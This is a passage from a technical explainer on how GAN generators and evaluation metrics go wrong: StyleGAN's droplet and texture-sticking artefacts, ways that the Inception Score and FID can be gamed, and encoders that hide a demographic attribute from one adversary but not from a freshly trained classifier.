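where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in that one map. The fraction gives the photograph's map a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the rest of the formula gives it the painting's values. StyleGAN has no painting, so it calculates the new mean and standard deviation from $w$.

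If you multiply a feature map by ten, its mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so the normalised map stays the same. If the earlier layers make one map ten times as strong as another, normalisation gives both a standard deviation of one and removes the ratio between them. The style then assigns new strengths, which it calculates from $w$ without using the maps. It could in principle restore the old ratio, since the earlier layers also depend on $w$. But each new strength is only a weighted sum of the numbers in $w$ plus a constant, while the strengths that the earlier layers produce can depend on $w$ in much more complicated ways.

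A style can amplify some maps tenfold or more, and StyleGAN's users can mix styles by giving different latent codes to different layers. The normalisation counteracts this amplification, which would otherwise give the later layers inputs of unpredictable size.

### One large value can rescale a whole map

In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found droplets in most of StyleGAN's images. Even when the droplet wasn't obvious in the finished image, it was present in the feature maps. It first appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64, affected every map from there on, and grew stronger at higher resolutions.

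They hypothesised that the droplet carries information about signal strength past the normalisation. A small example shows how this could work. Take a map of 64 by 64 positions whose 4,096 values are +1 or −1 in equal numbers, so that the standard deviation is 1. Now replace one of them with 640. The mean hardly moves, but the standard deviation becomes

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{4095 + 640^2}{4096}} \approx 10$$

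Normalisation divides every value by this standard deviation, so the ordinary values shrink from about 1 to about 0.1. A spike of 320 would give a standard deviation of about 5 and shrink them to about 0.2. The height of a single spike therefore sets the strength of the rest of the map. If one map has a spike of 640 and another has none, the ordinary values in the first will be about a tenth the size of those in the second after normalisation.

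Karras and colleagues support the hypothesis with two observations. The droplets disappeared completely when they removed the normalisation, and in perhaps one image in a thousand, no droplet formed and the image was severely corrupted. In their example, the image looked normal at 64 by 64 pixels. At 128 by 128, the droplet was missing and the facial features were too strong. The signal then overshot at 256 by 256, and several spurious droplets appeared at higher resolutions.

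### Normalising by what the designers expect

Removing the normalisation altogether would also have slightly improved FID, but users would have lost the ability to mix styles. Karras and colleagues instead replaced it with "demodulation", which adjusts the weights of each convolution and leaves the feature maps alone. Let $w_{ijk}$ be the weight connecting input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ of the filter, and let $s_i$ be the strength that the style gives to input map $i$. The new weights are

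$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. If the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of one, the square root is the standard deviation that output map $j$ should have. Dividing by it cancels the style's amplification on average. The divisor depends on the weights and the style but not on the contents of the maps, so a spike can't change it. A map that is unusually strong in a particular image also stays strong, which removes the need for a spike.

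The droplets disappeared, and style mixing still worked. FID on faces barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39, even though the droplets had affected practically every image.

The same remedy also worked in SPADE, a different generator whose normalisation layers follow a spatial layout such as a label map. In *Low Distortion Block-Resampling with Spatially Stochastic Networks*, Hong, Barnhart and colleagues (2020) found droplets in SPADE and switched to a normalisation based on expected statistics. Their example images no longer show droplets.

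### Spikes by chance?

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) argue instead, in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, that the spike has no function and is a side effect of noise. StyleGAN adds random noise to every position in each layer to create fine variation. Each layer has hundreds of maps, so one is likely to end up with a few very large values, especially in the background, which training constrains less than the face. Later layers pass these values on, and normalisation amplifies them.

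The amplification depends on area. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the values in a map is much larger than the rest, normalisation gives those values a size of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

A facial feature covering a tenth of the map gets a value of 3. An artefact covering four of the 1,024 positions in a 32 by 32 map, about the size Tan and colleagues observed, gets a value of 16. The spike of 640 in the earlier example gets 64. Both explanations therefore use the same arithmetic, but Karras and colleagues emphasise the shrinking background, while Tan and colleagues emphasise the growing spike.

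Tan and colleagues ran StyleGAN several times with the same latent code but different noise. The face hardly changed, but the droplet moved. They also switched off single feature maps in a version trained without noise. When they switched off the map with the largest value at the droplet's location in an 8 by 8 layer, the droplet moved elsewhere. Switching off the strongest map at the new location moved it again. In a 128 by 128 layer, switching off the strongest map changed only the droplet's colour or texture, because by that layer the spike in values had spread to many maps.

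They then retrained StyleGAN with one component changed at a time. Droplets still appeared when they removed the noise, the network that produces $w$, or the style adjustment that follows normalisation. The droplets disappeared only when pixel normalisation replaced instance normalisation. So although noise can influence where a droplet forms, it isn't necessary for one to form.

The result for pixel normalisation fits both explanations. This method divides the values of all the maps at each position by their root mean square. A spike can't grow, because the divisor includes the spike itself. The method also preserves the ratios between maps at that position, so there is no lost information for a spike to carry.

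Karras and colleagues found that images without a droplet are damaged, as expected if droplets carry information the generator needs. If droplets were useless accidents, images without one should look at least as good as the others. This is the best evidence that the generator relies on the spike, but it doesn't show how the spike arose, because accidental spikes could have led to the same damage. If they shrank the maps in nearly every training image, the later layers would have adapted to small values, and an image without a spike would have given them values that were far too large.

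The two explanations are compatible. The first spikes could arise by chance, and training could then preserve and enlarge those that help, much as the hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps may have grown from accidental traces. One could test whether the spike carries information by setting its height in each feature map to the average over many images. The pictures should get worse if differences in height between images matter, but hardly change if the later layers have merely adapted to a constant reduction.

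Language models, which use a different architecture, also develop extreme internal values and provide some evidence about what those values do. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of removing the normalisation and the extreme values separately. The baseline model had a peak value of about 6,000 and a final loss of 1.964. Replacing its normalisation layers with a function that treats each value separately reduced the peak to 73 but raised the loss to 2.216. When the researchers kept the normalisation and capped the values at 100, training diverged. Adding a learned gate that directly rescales the signal lowered the peak and slightly improved the loss. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the extreme values work with normalisation to rescale everything else. This makes it more plausible that extreme values serve the same function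 in StyleGAN, but doesn't establish that they do.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, often develop a few patches with unusually large values in visually redundant areas. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues confirmed that in several models these patches hold information about the whole image, but they consider the cause an open question.

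### Why the discriminator did not stop it

Unlike the faint signal hidden in CycleGAN's maps, the droplets were visible to people. Karras and colleagues found them puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect them too. If every generated image has a droplet and no real image does, an ideal discriminator can tell every generated image from a real one.

The discriminator may fail to detect the droplets partly because they are often inconspicuous. They are always in the feature maps but not always obvious in the finished image, and those that Tan and colleagues show are usually away from the face. A discriminator with limited capacity may separate real images from generated ones better by relying on eyes and skin.

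It's also possible that the discriminator did detect the droplets but the generator couldn't easily remove them. In the example above, halving the spike from 640 to 320 doubles every other value in the map, which would make the image worse unless the next layer's weights changed at the same time. Gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss, so it may keep a droplet that raises the loss if every nearby change would raise it further. Researchers could test which explanation is right by painting over the droplets in finished images and measuring how much the discriminator's estimates rise. A large rise would mean it had detected them.

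### Fur that stays on the same pixels

In 2019, Karras and colleagues also noticed that when a generated head turned, its teeth stayed aligned with the camera. They attributed this flaw to progressive growing, in which training starts with small images and later adds layers for larger ones. Each resolution is temporarily the final one, so its layers learn to produce as much fine detail as they can, which interferes with the later layers. StyleGAN2 abandoned progressive growing, but the problem remained.

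Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, called this problem "texture sticking" and showed it in two ways. First, they averaged many images made from slightly different latent codes. Every detail should move a little from image to image, so the average should be evenly blurred, but StyleGAN2's average still had sharp fur. Second, they changed the latent code gradually, cut the same short column of pixels from every frame and placed the columns side by side. Moving hairs should have made wavy lines, but StyleGAN2's made horizontal streaks because they stayed on the same pixels.

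The designers had expected coarse features to determine where fine ones go. A head carries its nose along when it moves, and the nose carries the pores of the skin. A convolution also applies the same weights everywhere, so an ideal one gives later layers no information about a pixel's absolute position. In StyleGAN2 that information came from several unintended sources:

- Image borders. Convolutions near the edge include artificial padding, which reveals where the edge is.
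- Noise inputs. StyleGAN2 adds noise pixel by pixel, so the noise belongs to the pixel grid and not to the face.
- Aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the signal it represents.

Aliasing in a generator has two causes, the first of which is imperfect enlargement. If a network enlarges a 4 by 4 map to 8 by 8 by repeating each value, the original pixels remain visible as small blocks, and later layers can distinguish odd positions from even ones. Going from 4 to 1024 takes eight doublings, which could in principle provide eight binary digits of position in each direction, enough to locate a pixel within its original 256-by-256-pixel cell. Smoother enlargement leaves fainter traces, but training can amplify them. The second cause is the simple functions that networks apply to each value, such as setting negative numbers to zero. These functions create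 sharp corners that the pixel grid can't represent accurately.

The adversarial loss does not penalize the generator for using these cues. The discriminator evaluates still images, in which fur attached to the screen looks as real as fur attached to a cat. Sticking is therefore a shortcut, and the flaw becomes visible when someone makes a video.

### Removing the position cues

Karras and colleagues rebuilt the generator so that shifting its input would shift the output by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. To measure it, they compared the image from a shifted input with a shifted copy of the original image:

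$$\text{EQ-T} = 10\log_{10}\frac{I_{max}^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(t(z_0)) - t(g(z_0)))^2\big]}$$

Here $g$ is the generator for a given latent code, $z_0$ its input grid, $t$ the shift and $I_{max}$ the width of the brightness range. The result is in decibels, and higher is better. "Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" reports a series of cumulative design changes, with every version trained on unaligned photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels.

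| Change | FID | EQ-T |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can shift | 4.79 | 16.2 |
| Remove the noise inputs | 4.54 | 15.8 |
| Simplify the generator | 5.21 | 19.5 |
| Add a margin around the image and improve enlargement | 6.02 | 24.6 |
| Filter the output of the pointwise functions | 6.35 | 30.6 |
| Filter out more high frequencies | 4.78 | 43.9 |
| Let $w$ shift and rotate the input | 4.64 | 45.2 |
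| Choose separate filters for each layer | 4.62 | 63.0 |

A score of 16.2 decibels means a typical error of 15% of the brightness range, and a score of 63.0 means an error of less than 0.1%. The last version is StyleGAN3-T. A related version, StyleGAN3-R, also handles rotation.

Removing the noise inputs did not help by itself, presumably because the network could still get position information from other cues. But when Karras and colleagues restored noise to the finished StyleGAN3-T, it lost most of the benefit, and its score fell from 63.0 to 24.5. Even faint traces of position information mattered, so the final design needed much stronger filters than image processing normally uses.

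FID changed over the course of the redesign, but it did not track the sticking. It got worse in the middle of the table, probably because the new filters restricted what the feature maps could contain, and then recovered. The first and last versions have almost the same FID even though they behave very differently in motion. Sometimes the worse design even had the better FID. In StyleGAN3-R, omitting the temporary increase in resolution around the pointwise functions improved FID from 4.50 to 4.38 but lowered EQ-T from 66.7 to 40.0. On aligned portraits at full resolution, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 2.70, compared with 2.79 for StyleGAN3-T and 3.07 for StyleGAN3-R. The eyes are always in about the same place in aligned portraits, so a pixel's position may be useful information there.

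In the videos that Karras and colleagues published, hair and skin now move with the head. Some of the new generators' feature maps encode coordinates that follow the surfaces of objects, which StyleGAN2's maps did not appear to do. However, training StyleGAN3-T on full-size portraits took 42% more computing time. Karras and colleagues also point out that a generator of retro pixel graphics may need information about the pixel grid, because jagged edges are part of the style.

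StyleGAN3 still produces other artefacts. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads*, which presents a competing generator, reported in 2022 that nearly every sample in a selected set of StyleGAN3 images had bands in the skin texture. Teeth also still fail to follow a turning head. Karras and colleagues changed only the generator, and they suspect that the discriminator has learned to give higher scores to images with front teeth at particular pixel positions. If so, training still rewards the generator for putting teeth in a fixed place, even though it has lost its unintended position cues.

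## High scores without good images

StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3-T get nearly the same FID, although StyleGAN2's hair sticks in place when the head moves. Researchers still rank generators by FID, as they once did by the Inception Score. These scores are also objectives, and a set of images can score well on them without being realistic or varied.

### One memorised picture per class

Both scores depend on Inception, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Given an image $x$, it outputs a probability $p(y|x)$ for every class $y$. Averaging these outputs over all the generated images gives $p(y)$, and the Inception Score is

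$$IS = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[KL\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right]\right)$$

The divergence is large when Inception confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together spread over many classes. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) show that the logarithm of the score equals $H(y) - H(y|x)$, the uncertainty about a generated image's class before Inception processes it minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. The second term lies between zero and the first, which is at most $\log 1000$, so the score lies between 1 and 1,000.

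Suppose a generator has memorised one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes and outputs them in turn. If Inception assigns each photograph to its class with certainty, $p(y|x)$ is 1 for that class and $p(y)$ is 1/1000 for every class. The divergence is then $\log\frac{1}{1/1000} = \log 1000$ for each photograph, and the score is 1,000, the maximum. The formula doesn't measure variety within a class or compare the output with real images.

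Barratt and Sharma reached nearly the same score without any photographs. They started from random pixels, picked a class, and repeatedly adjusted every pixel to raise Inception's probability for that class. Cycling through all the classes produced images that scored 986. When they started from the outputs of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the score was about 900, though the images looked no more natural than before. The best published scores at the time were around 10, mostly for CIFAR-10. Real ImageNet photographs don't come close to 1,000 either. According to Barratt and Sharma, Inception's predictions for validation photographs have an average of 1.97 bits of uncertainty about the class, so photographs spread evenly over the classes should score about $2^{9.97-1.97} = 2^8$, or 256.

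These are adversarial examples. Salimans and colleagues warned, when they proposed the score, that optimising it directly would produce them. A simpler example shows that the problem isn't just a quirk of neural networks. Suppose the data are numbers from two overlapping bell curves, one centred on −1 and the other on 1, and a perfect classifier estimates which curve each number came from. Numbers near zero are ambiguous, so a generator that reproduces the data exactly loses points for them. The generator with the highest possible score outputs only enormous positive and negative numbers, which the data almost never contain.

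The score also means little for images that don't fit Inception's classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cat and truck, but the ten labels Inception most often gives its images include "milk can" and "threshing machine". The average uncertainty of Inception's predictions is 4.7 bits for these images and 6.5 bits for random noise.

### Two sets with the same mean and covariance

FID does compare generated images with real ones. It uses the 2,048 numbers in Inception's second-to-last layer, just before the class probabilities. Let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the mean and covariance of these features over the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ the same quantities for the generated images. Then

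$$FID = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the average features, which grows if, say, the generated images contain too little of some texture. The second term compares how much the features vary and which of them vary together, so it grows if the generator leaves out part of the variety. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, whose standard deviations are $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, the formula shrinks to

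$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

FID compares only the means and covariances of the features. If a feature of the real images follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a generator that produces only the values −1 and +1, equally often, gets a perfect FID of zero. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement score, extends this construction to any number of features, using two points for each. Inception has 2,048 features, so 4,096 points are enough for a perfect score if their positions and frequencies are chosen suitably.

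Those are points in feature space, and it isn't obvious that any picture corresponds to them. *What FID Hides* (2026) shows that pictures can do much the same. It describes optimising the pixels of 512 small images, starting from noise, until their features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images remained unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the photographs, because FID is inflated for small samples and only the optimised images could be fitted to the quirks of that particular reference set. Still, a metric of image quality should not rank unrecognisable pictures above photographs under any sampling scheme.

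### Seat belts and bow ties

A less drastic manipulation leaves the generated images unchanged. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, first mapped which parts of a generated portrait affect FID most and found that they were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces or people, so Inception labels portraits by whatever else they contain, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap, and FID is most sensitive to those regions.

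They then tested how much FID would fall if the generated portraits merely contained the right share of seat belts. They generated images with StyleGAN2 and discarded those whose most likely ImageNet class already had enough images, until the class counts matched those of the real photographs. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. For faces, it fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

In a second, more thorough version, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues left the generator unchanged and selected 50,000 of 250,000 generated images. They gave each image a weight for the selection and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to make FID as low as possible. FID fell by 66% for faces, from 5.30 to 1.78, and by 72% for pictures of places, from 12.96 to 3.59. They remark that a 60% improvement would normally count as a breakthrough and should be obvious at a glance, but they could not find a clear improvement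 in the selected images. Artefacts were about equally common in images with large and small weights, so the selection hadn't just removed the failures.

As a check, they computed the same kind of distance with other feature extractors. With CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, the distance for faces fell by only 4%. With ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, it fell by 37%. Most of the gain therefore came from matching ImageNet classes, although the small drop with CLIP means the images may also have improved slightly. Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the same Inception features with a different formula, fell by 88%, so changing the formula doesn't fix the problem if the features stay the same.

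A GAN can gain this advantage without anyone selecting images. Projected FastGAN's discriminator is built on a network trained to classify ImageNet, so it responds readily to seat belts and bow ties, and training can reward the generator for reproducing them in the right proportions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces when both had similar FIDs and similar variety. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and the distance in CLIP features was roughly 40% lower for StyleGAN2. Projected FastGAN's developers had also found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. This is good evidence that FID overrated Projected FastGAN. The explanation that its generator learned to match ImageNet features through the discriminator is plausible but rests on this one comparison.

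### Teaching a classifier with generated pictures

If a generator has learned what balloons look like, a classifier trained on its pictures should recognise real balloons. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested this in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every picture in the ImageNet training set with a generated picture of the same class, trained a standard classifier on the generated pictures, and measured its accuracy on real photographs.

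BigGAN-deep was one of the best GANs of its day. A classifier trained on its 256-by-256-pixel images correctly classified 42.7% of real photographs, compared with 73.1% for one trained on real images, a relative fall of 41.6%. When the right class only had to be among the classifier's top five classes, the relative fall was 27.9%. The abstract of the paper reporting these results swaps the two percentages. Accuracy was zero for four classes, including balloons and spatulas.

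BigGAN-deep has a setting called truncation, which redraws any random input too far from zero. A low setting gives cleaner but less varied images. The table also includes VQ-VAE-2, which is not a GAN. It compresses images into codes and learns to produce new codes. Ravuri and Vinyals also used it to compress and restore the real photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception Score | FID |
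|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 332 | 2.5 |
| Real photographs restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 204 | 8.7 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 43 | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 109 | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 215 | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 339 | 20.8 |

At a truncation of 0.2, BigGAN-deep has a higher Inception Score than the real photographs, yet a classifier trained on its images is right only one time in 20. FID does penalise this loss of variety. But BigGAN-deep's images at a truncation of 1.0 get a better FID than restored photographs that look nearly identical to the originals. VQ-VAE-2 has a far worse FID than BigGAN-deep, although classifiers trained on its images are much more accurate. The mismatch between FID and classifier accuracy was even larger at 128 by 128 pixels, where training on images from another model, HAM, gave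 higher accuracy than training on BigGAN-deep's (54.1% against 40.6%) despite a much worse FID (46.1 against 4.2).

Ravuri and Vinyals acknowledge that classification accuracy has loopholes too. A generator that memorised the training set would score as well as the real photographs. One that produced a real-looking image half the time and pure noise otherwise might also score well, since the noise wouldn't necessarily make the classifier worse at labelling photographs. The score depends more on variety than on image quality, so a developer who wants a few beautiful pictures may reasonably prefer a model that scores poorly. BigGAN-deep's low scores do show that it had not captured the data distribution, however close its FID at the lower resolution was to that of real images.

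### A reward for being easy to classify

Some GANs have a preference for recognisable images in the training objective itself. In an auxiliary-classifier GAN, the discriminator also predicts the class of each image. *Self Paced Adversarial Training for Multimodal Few-shot Learning* (2018), which uses such a GAN to make extra training pictures for rare classes, writes the additional term as the expected logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The discriminator and the generator both benefit from raising it. If $C$ is the auxiliary classifier and $y$ the class requested from the generator, the generator's extra reward is

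$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\left[\log C(y\,|\,G(z,y))\right]$$

This is meant to make the generator produce a husky when asked for one. But some real photographs of huskies look just as much like wolves. If the classifier gives such an image a probability of 1/2 of being a husky, the generator's penalty is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with only about 0.01 for a typical husky recognised with 99% confidence. The generator can therefore lower its loss by avoiding ambiguous huskies, even though the data contain them.

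Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, identified what is missing from the objective. As *GANs Conditioning Methods* (2024), a survey, summarises their argument, the auxiliary classifier's decision boundaries can confine the generated images, which explains why they vary so little within each class. A short derivation shows why. Write $q(y|x)$ for the probability that a generated image $x$ came from a request for class $y$, and $p(y|x)$ for the corresponding probability in the real data, which an ideal auxiliary classifier would output. The generator's expected penalty is then

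$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(y|x)] = H_q(y|x) + \mathbb{E}_q\left[KL\big(q(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x)\big)\right]$$

The divergence on the right is zero if generated images are ambiguous in the same way as real ones, but the entropy $H_q(y|x)$ is zero only if no generated image is ambiguous. Higher entropy also lowers the Inception Score, so an auxiliary-classifier GAN trains on something close to that score, computed with its own classifier. Only the adversarial loss discourages the generator from leaving out ambiguous images.

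Gong and colleagues added a twin classifier that learns only from generated images. The twin predicts the requested class, and the generator is rewarded when the twin is wrong. The optimal twin's expected log-probability is $-H_q(y|x)$, so with equal weights the new term cancels the unwanted entropy and leaves only the divergence. The survey reports that this made the generated images more varied, both in theory and in experiments.

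### Choosing a model by its score

Barratt and Sharma optimised pixels, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted portraits, directly for a good score. Most researchers instead train a generator on another loss and use the score to decide when to stop, which settings to keep or which architecture to publish. Barratt and Sharma argue that this optimises the score indirectly and that over the years it would push a whole field towards adversarial examples. They did not test the claim, and they expected a significant effect only if researchers kept selecting by the score for a long time.

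Choosing among trained models by score gives much less room to exploit the score than searching over pixels. If a researcher picks the best of ten GANs, all ten were trained against a discriminator, so none will produce coloured noise. The harm depends on how the candidates differ. BigGAN-deep's truncation settings are a convenient example because the model was not trained on Inception Score or FID. Choosing by Inception Score would select a truncation of 0.2, which produces a nearly useless training set, whereas choosing by FID would select 1.0, which gives accuracy less than four percentage points below the best setting.

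Kynkäänniemi and colleagues likewise consider FID dependable for following a single training run or comparing small changes in settings, citing practitioners who had together trained more than 10,000 models. They distrust it for comparing different architectures or training methods, because one model may happen to reproduce seat belts better. Their comparison of StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN is of this second kind, as is the comparison of two brain-scan translators that had nearly equal FIDs but produced very different numbers of false tumour pixels.

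FIDs from different papers can also differ simply because they were computed with different copies of Inception. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues evaluated the same StyleGAN2 generator with copies from two software libraries and got FIDs of 5.30 and 3.69. Repeating the evaluation with new random images changed the result by only about 0.04.

### Features that agree better with people

Since so much depends on Inception's features, an obvious remedy is to use a better network. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 scores and nine feature extractors with human judgements of images from many kinds of generator. People found the images of diffusion models very realistic, but FID and other common scores did not reflect this. The researchers recommended DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, so its features are not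 tied to a list of classes.

Training a feature extractor without labels doesn't guarantee that it will match human judgement. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which DINOv2 agreed best with people's ability to tell real images from generated ones on almost every score, while SimCLRv2, which also learned without labels, showed almost no agreement. Training on the same kind of images doesn't guarantee a good extractor either. In radiology, *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) cites a result that features learned from medical scans matched human judgements of realism less well than features learned from ImageNet.

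Scores based on DINOv2 have weaknesses too. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large collection of images, finds that the distance depends on the size of the DINOv2 model and on whether it has registers, extra slots that absorb the extreme internal values common in vision transformers. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) describes a generator with near-total mode collapse that still scored high on precision and density, two measures of how closely individual images resemble real ones. Neither measure accounts for missing variety, so replacing the features can't fix this. The paper also tests its generators with extractors that weren't used in training, which matters more as developers start to train on the scores.

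### FID as a training loss

For years FID was used almost only for evaluation, because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images and training on it would require computing gradients through all of them at every step. Some developers used it as a loss anyway. *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) adds FID to the adversarial training of a generator that paints defects onto pictures of roads, and reports that FID fell from 37.04 to 32.68. This is weak evidence of better images, because the generator was trained to lower FID. The paper's example images are more informative, and show fewer artefacts around the defects with the new loss.

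*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to optimise FID at full scale. The method keeps running averages of the features' mean and covariance over many batches, but computes gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. It was applied to already trained generators related to diffusion models, which could then produce an image in one step. The best FID was 0.72, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 1.68 that real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score against the training set.

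They also trained the same small generator on the features of SigLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures, and MAE, one that learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. They did not use CLIP in the training. The last column gives the distance in CLIP features as a multiple of the distance for real validation photographs.

| Features used for the loss | FID | Inception Score | CLIP distance |
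|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 255 | 23.3 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 295 | 21.1 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 399 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 308 | 9.8 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1.0 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP distance by only a tenth. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID but halved the CLIP distance. SigLIP and CLIP both learned from captions, so the CLIP distance may be biased toward SigLIP training, but the example images are consistent with the CLIP results. Yang and colleagues found that the model with the lowest FID did not produce the best samples, and that the models trained on newer features produced better-formed objects. All the generators, including the original, had higher Inception Scores than the photographs.

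FID still has some value as a loss, since the generator trained on Inception features also produced better-looking images than the original. When Yang and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of images, people preferred the generators trained on the three combined feature sets to the originals, but still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images.

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a run in which this training went on for longer. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance in Inception features fell by 29.4% while the distance in CLIP features rose by 8.5%, which they call "Fréchet hacking". In a separate demonstration, they left a generator unchanged and searched for a single pattern of noise to add to all its images. The best pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, although it was plainly visible and made the pictures worse.

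*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) proposes a related training method, FIDgrad, which rewards each generated image according to how much FID would fall if such images became slightly more common. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues followed much the same signal when they adjusted the weights of their portraits, and they found many ways to lower FID without improving the pictures. A generator should have even more ways to do this, because it can change its images as well as their frequencies.

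To fix this, Gao and colleagues propose bringing back an adversary. One feature extractor keeps training to maximize the distance between real and generated images while the generator trains to reduce it, so blind spots in the features don't last long. The first version also had a loophole. Doubling every feature quadruples the distance without revealing any new difference between the images, and the adversary's features grew by several orders of magnitude. FID rose from 1.00 to 10.69 and image quality collapsed. Gao and colleagues closed this loophole by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have the same spread.

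With the rescaling, FID fell to 0.79. The average distance in three feature spaces not used in training, again as a multiple of the distance for real photographs, fell from 8.45 to 6.03. Adding an ordinary GAN discriminator instead lowered FID to 0.90 but raised that average to 8.90. The adversary helped the largest of the other generators less, lowering its average from 2.69 to 2.50. Inception worked best of the networks tried as a starting point for the adversary, even though its fixed features had been so easy to exploit.

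## Encoders that hide an attribute from one adversary but not from the next

Gao and colleagues trained an adversary because a generator can exploit what fixed features miss. An adversary can miss things too, which matters when developers use one to remove information. Suppose a company wants to screen job applications without regard to gender. Leaving gender out of the data isn't enough, because the wording of an application can reveal it. The developers could train an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that the numbers are useful for the main task but an adversary can't predict gender from them. They want the numbers to contain no information about gender, but the encoder can meet its training objective by making only this adversary fail.

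### Reversing the gradient

The usual training method comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014), which had a different purpose. It aimed to make a classifier trained on labelled images from one source, such as computer graphics, work on unlabelled images from another, such as photographs. The adversary predicts which source an encoding came from, and the encoder trains to make that prediction fail.

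For a protected attribute $a$ and a main-task label $y$, let $e$ be the encoder, $c$ the main classifier and $d$ the adversary. The objective is

$$\min_{e,c}\,\max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(c(e(x)),\, y) - \lambda\, L(d(e(x)),\, a)\big]$$

where $L$ is a classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial part. Ganin and Lempitsky placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the encoding forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. A single run of ordinary gradient descent then improves the adversary's predictions while changing the encoder to make them worse.

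Ganin and Lempitsky reasoned that the adversary's loss indicates how similar the two sets of encodings are, provided the adversary is optimal. In practice, training updates the adversary a little at a time, as it does a GAN's discriminator, so the adversary isn't optimal.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on Twitter messages. They removed the emojis and mentions. The two main tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user.

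The protected attributes were race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording, with African-American English and Standard American English standing in for Black and white authors. Because the labels depended partly on wording, race was unusually easy to predict from language. The gender and age labels came from manual annotations of 436 users. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing gave 50% accuracy and knowing the attribute didn't help with the main task.

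During training on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy for race fell to around 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same encodings. It reached 56.0% accuracy on those encodings and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For the other attributes, too, the new classifier did better than the adversary, which always finished within four percentage points of 50%.

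| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

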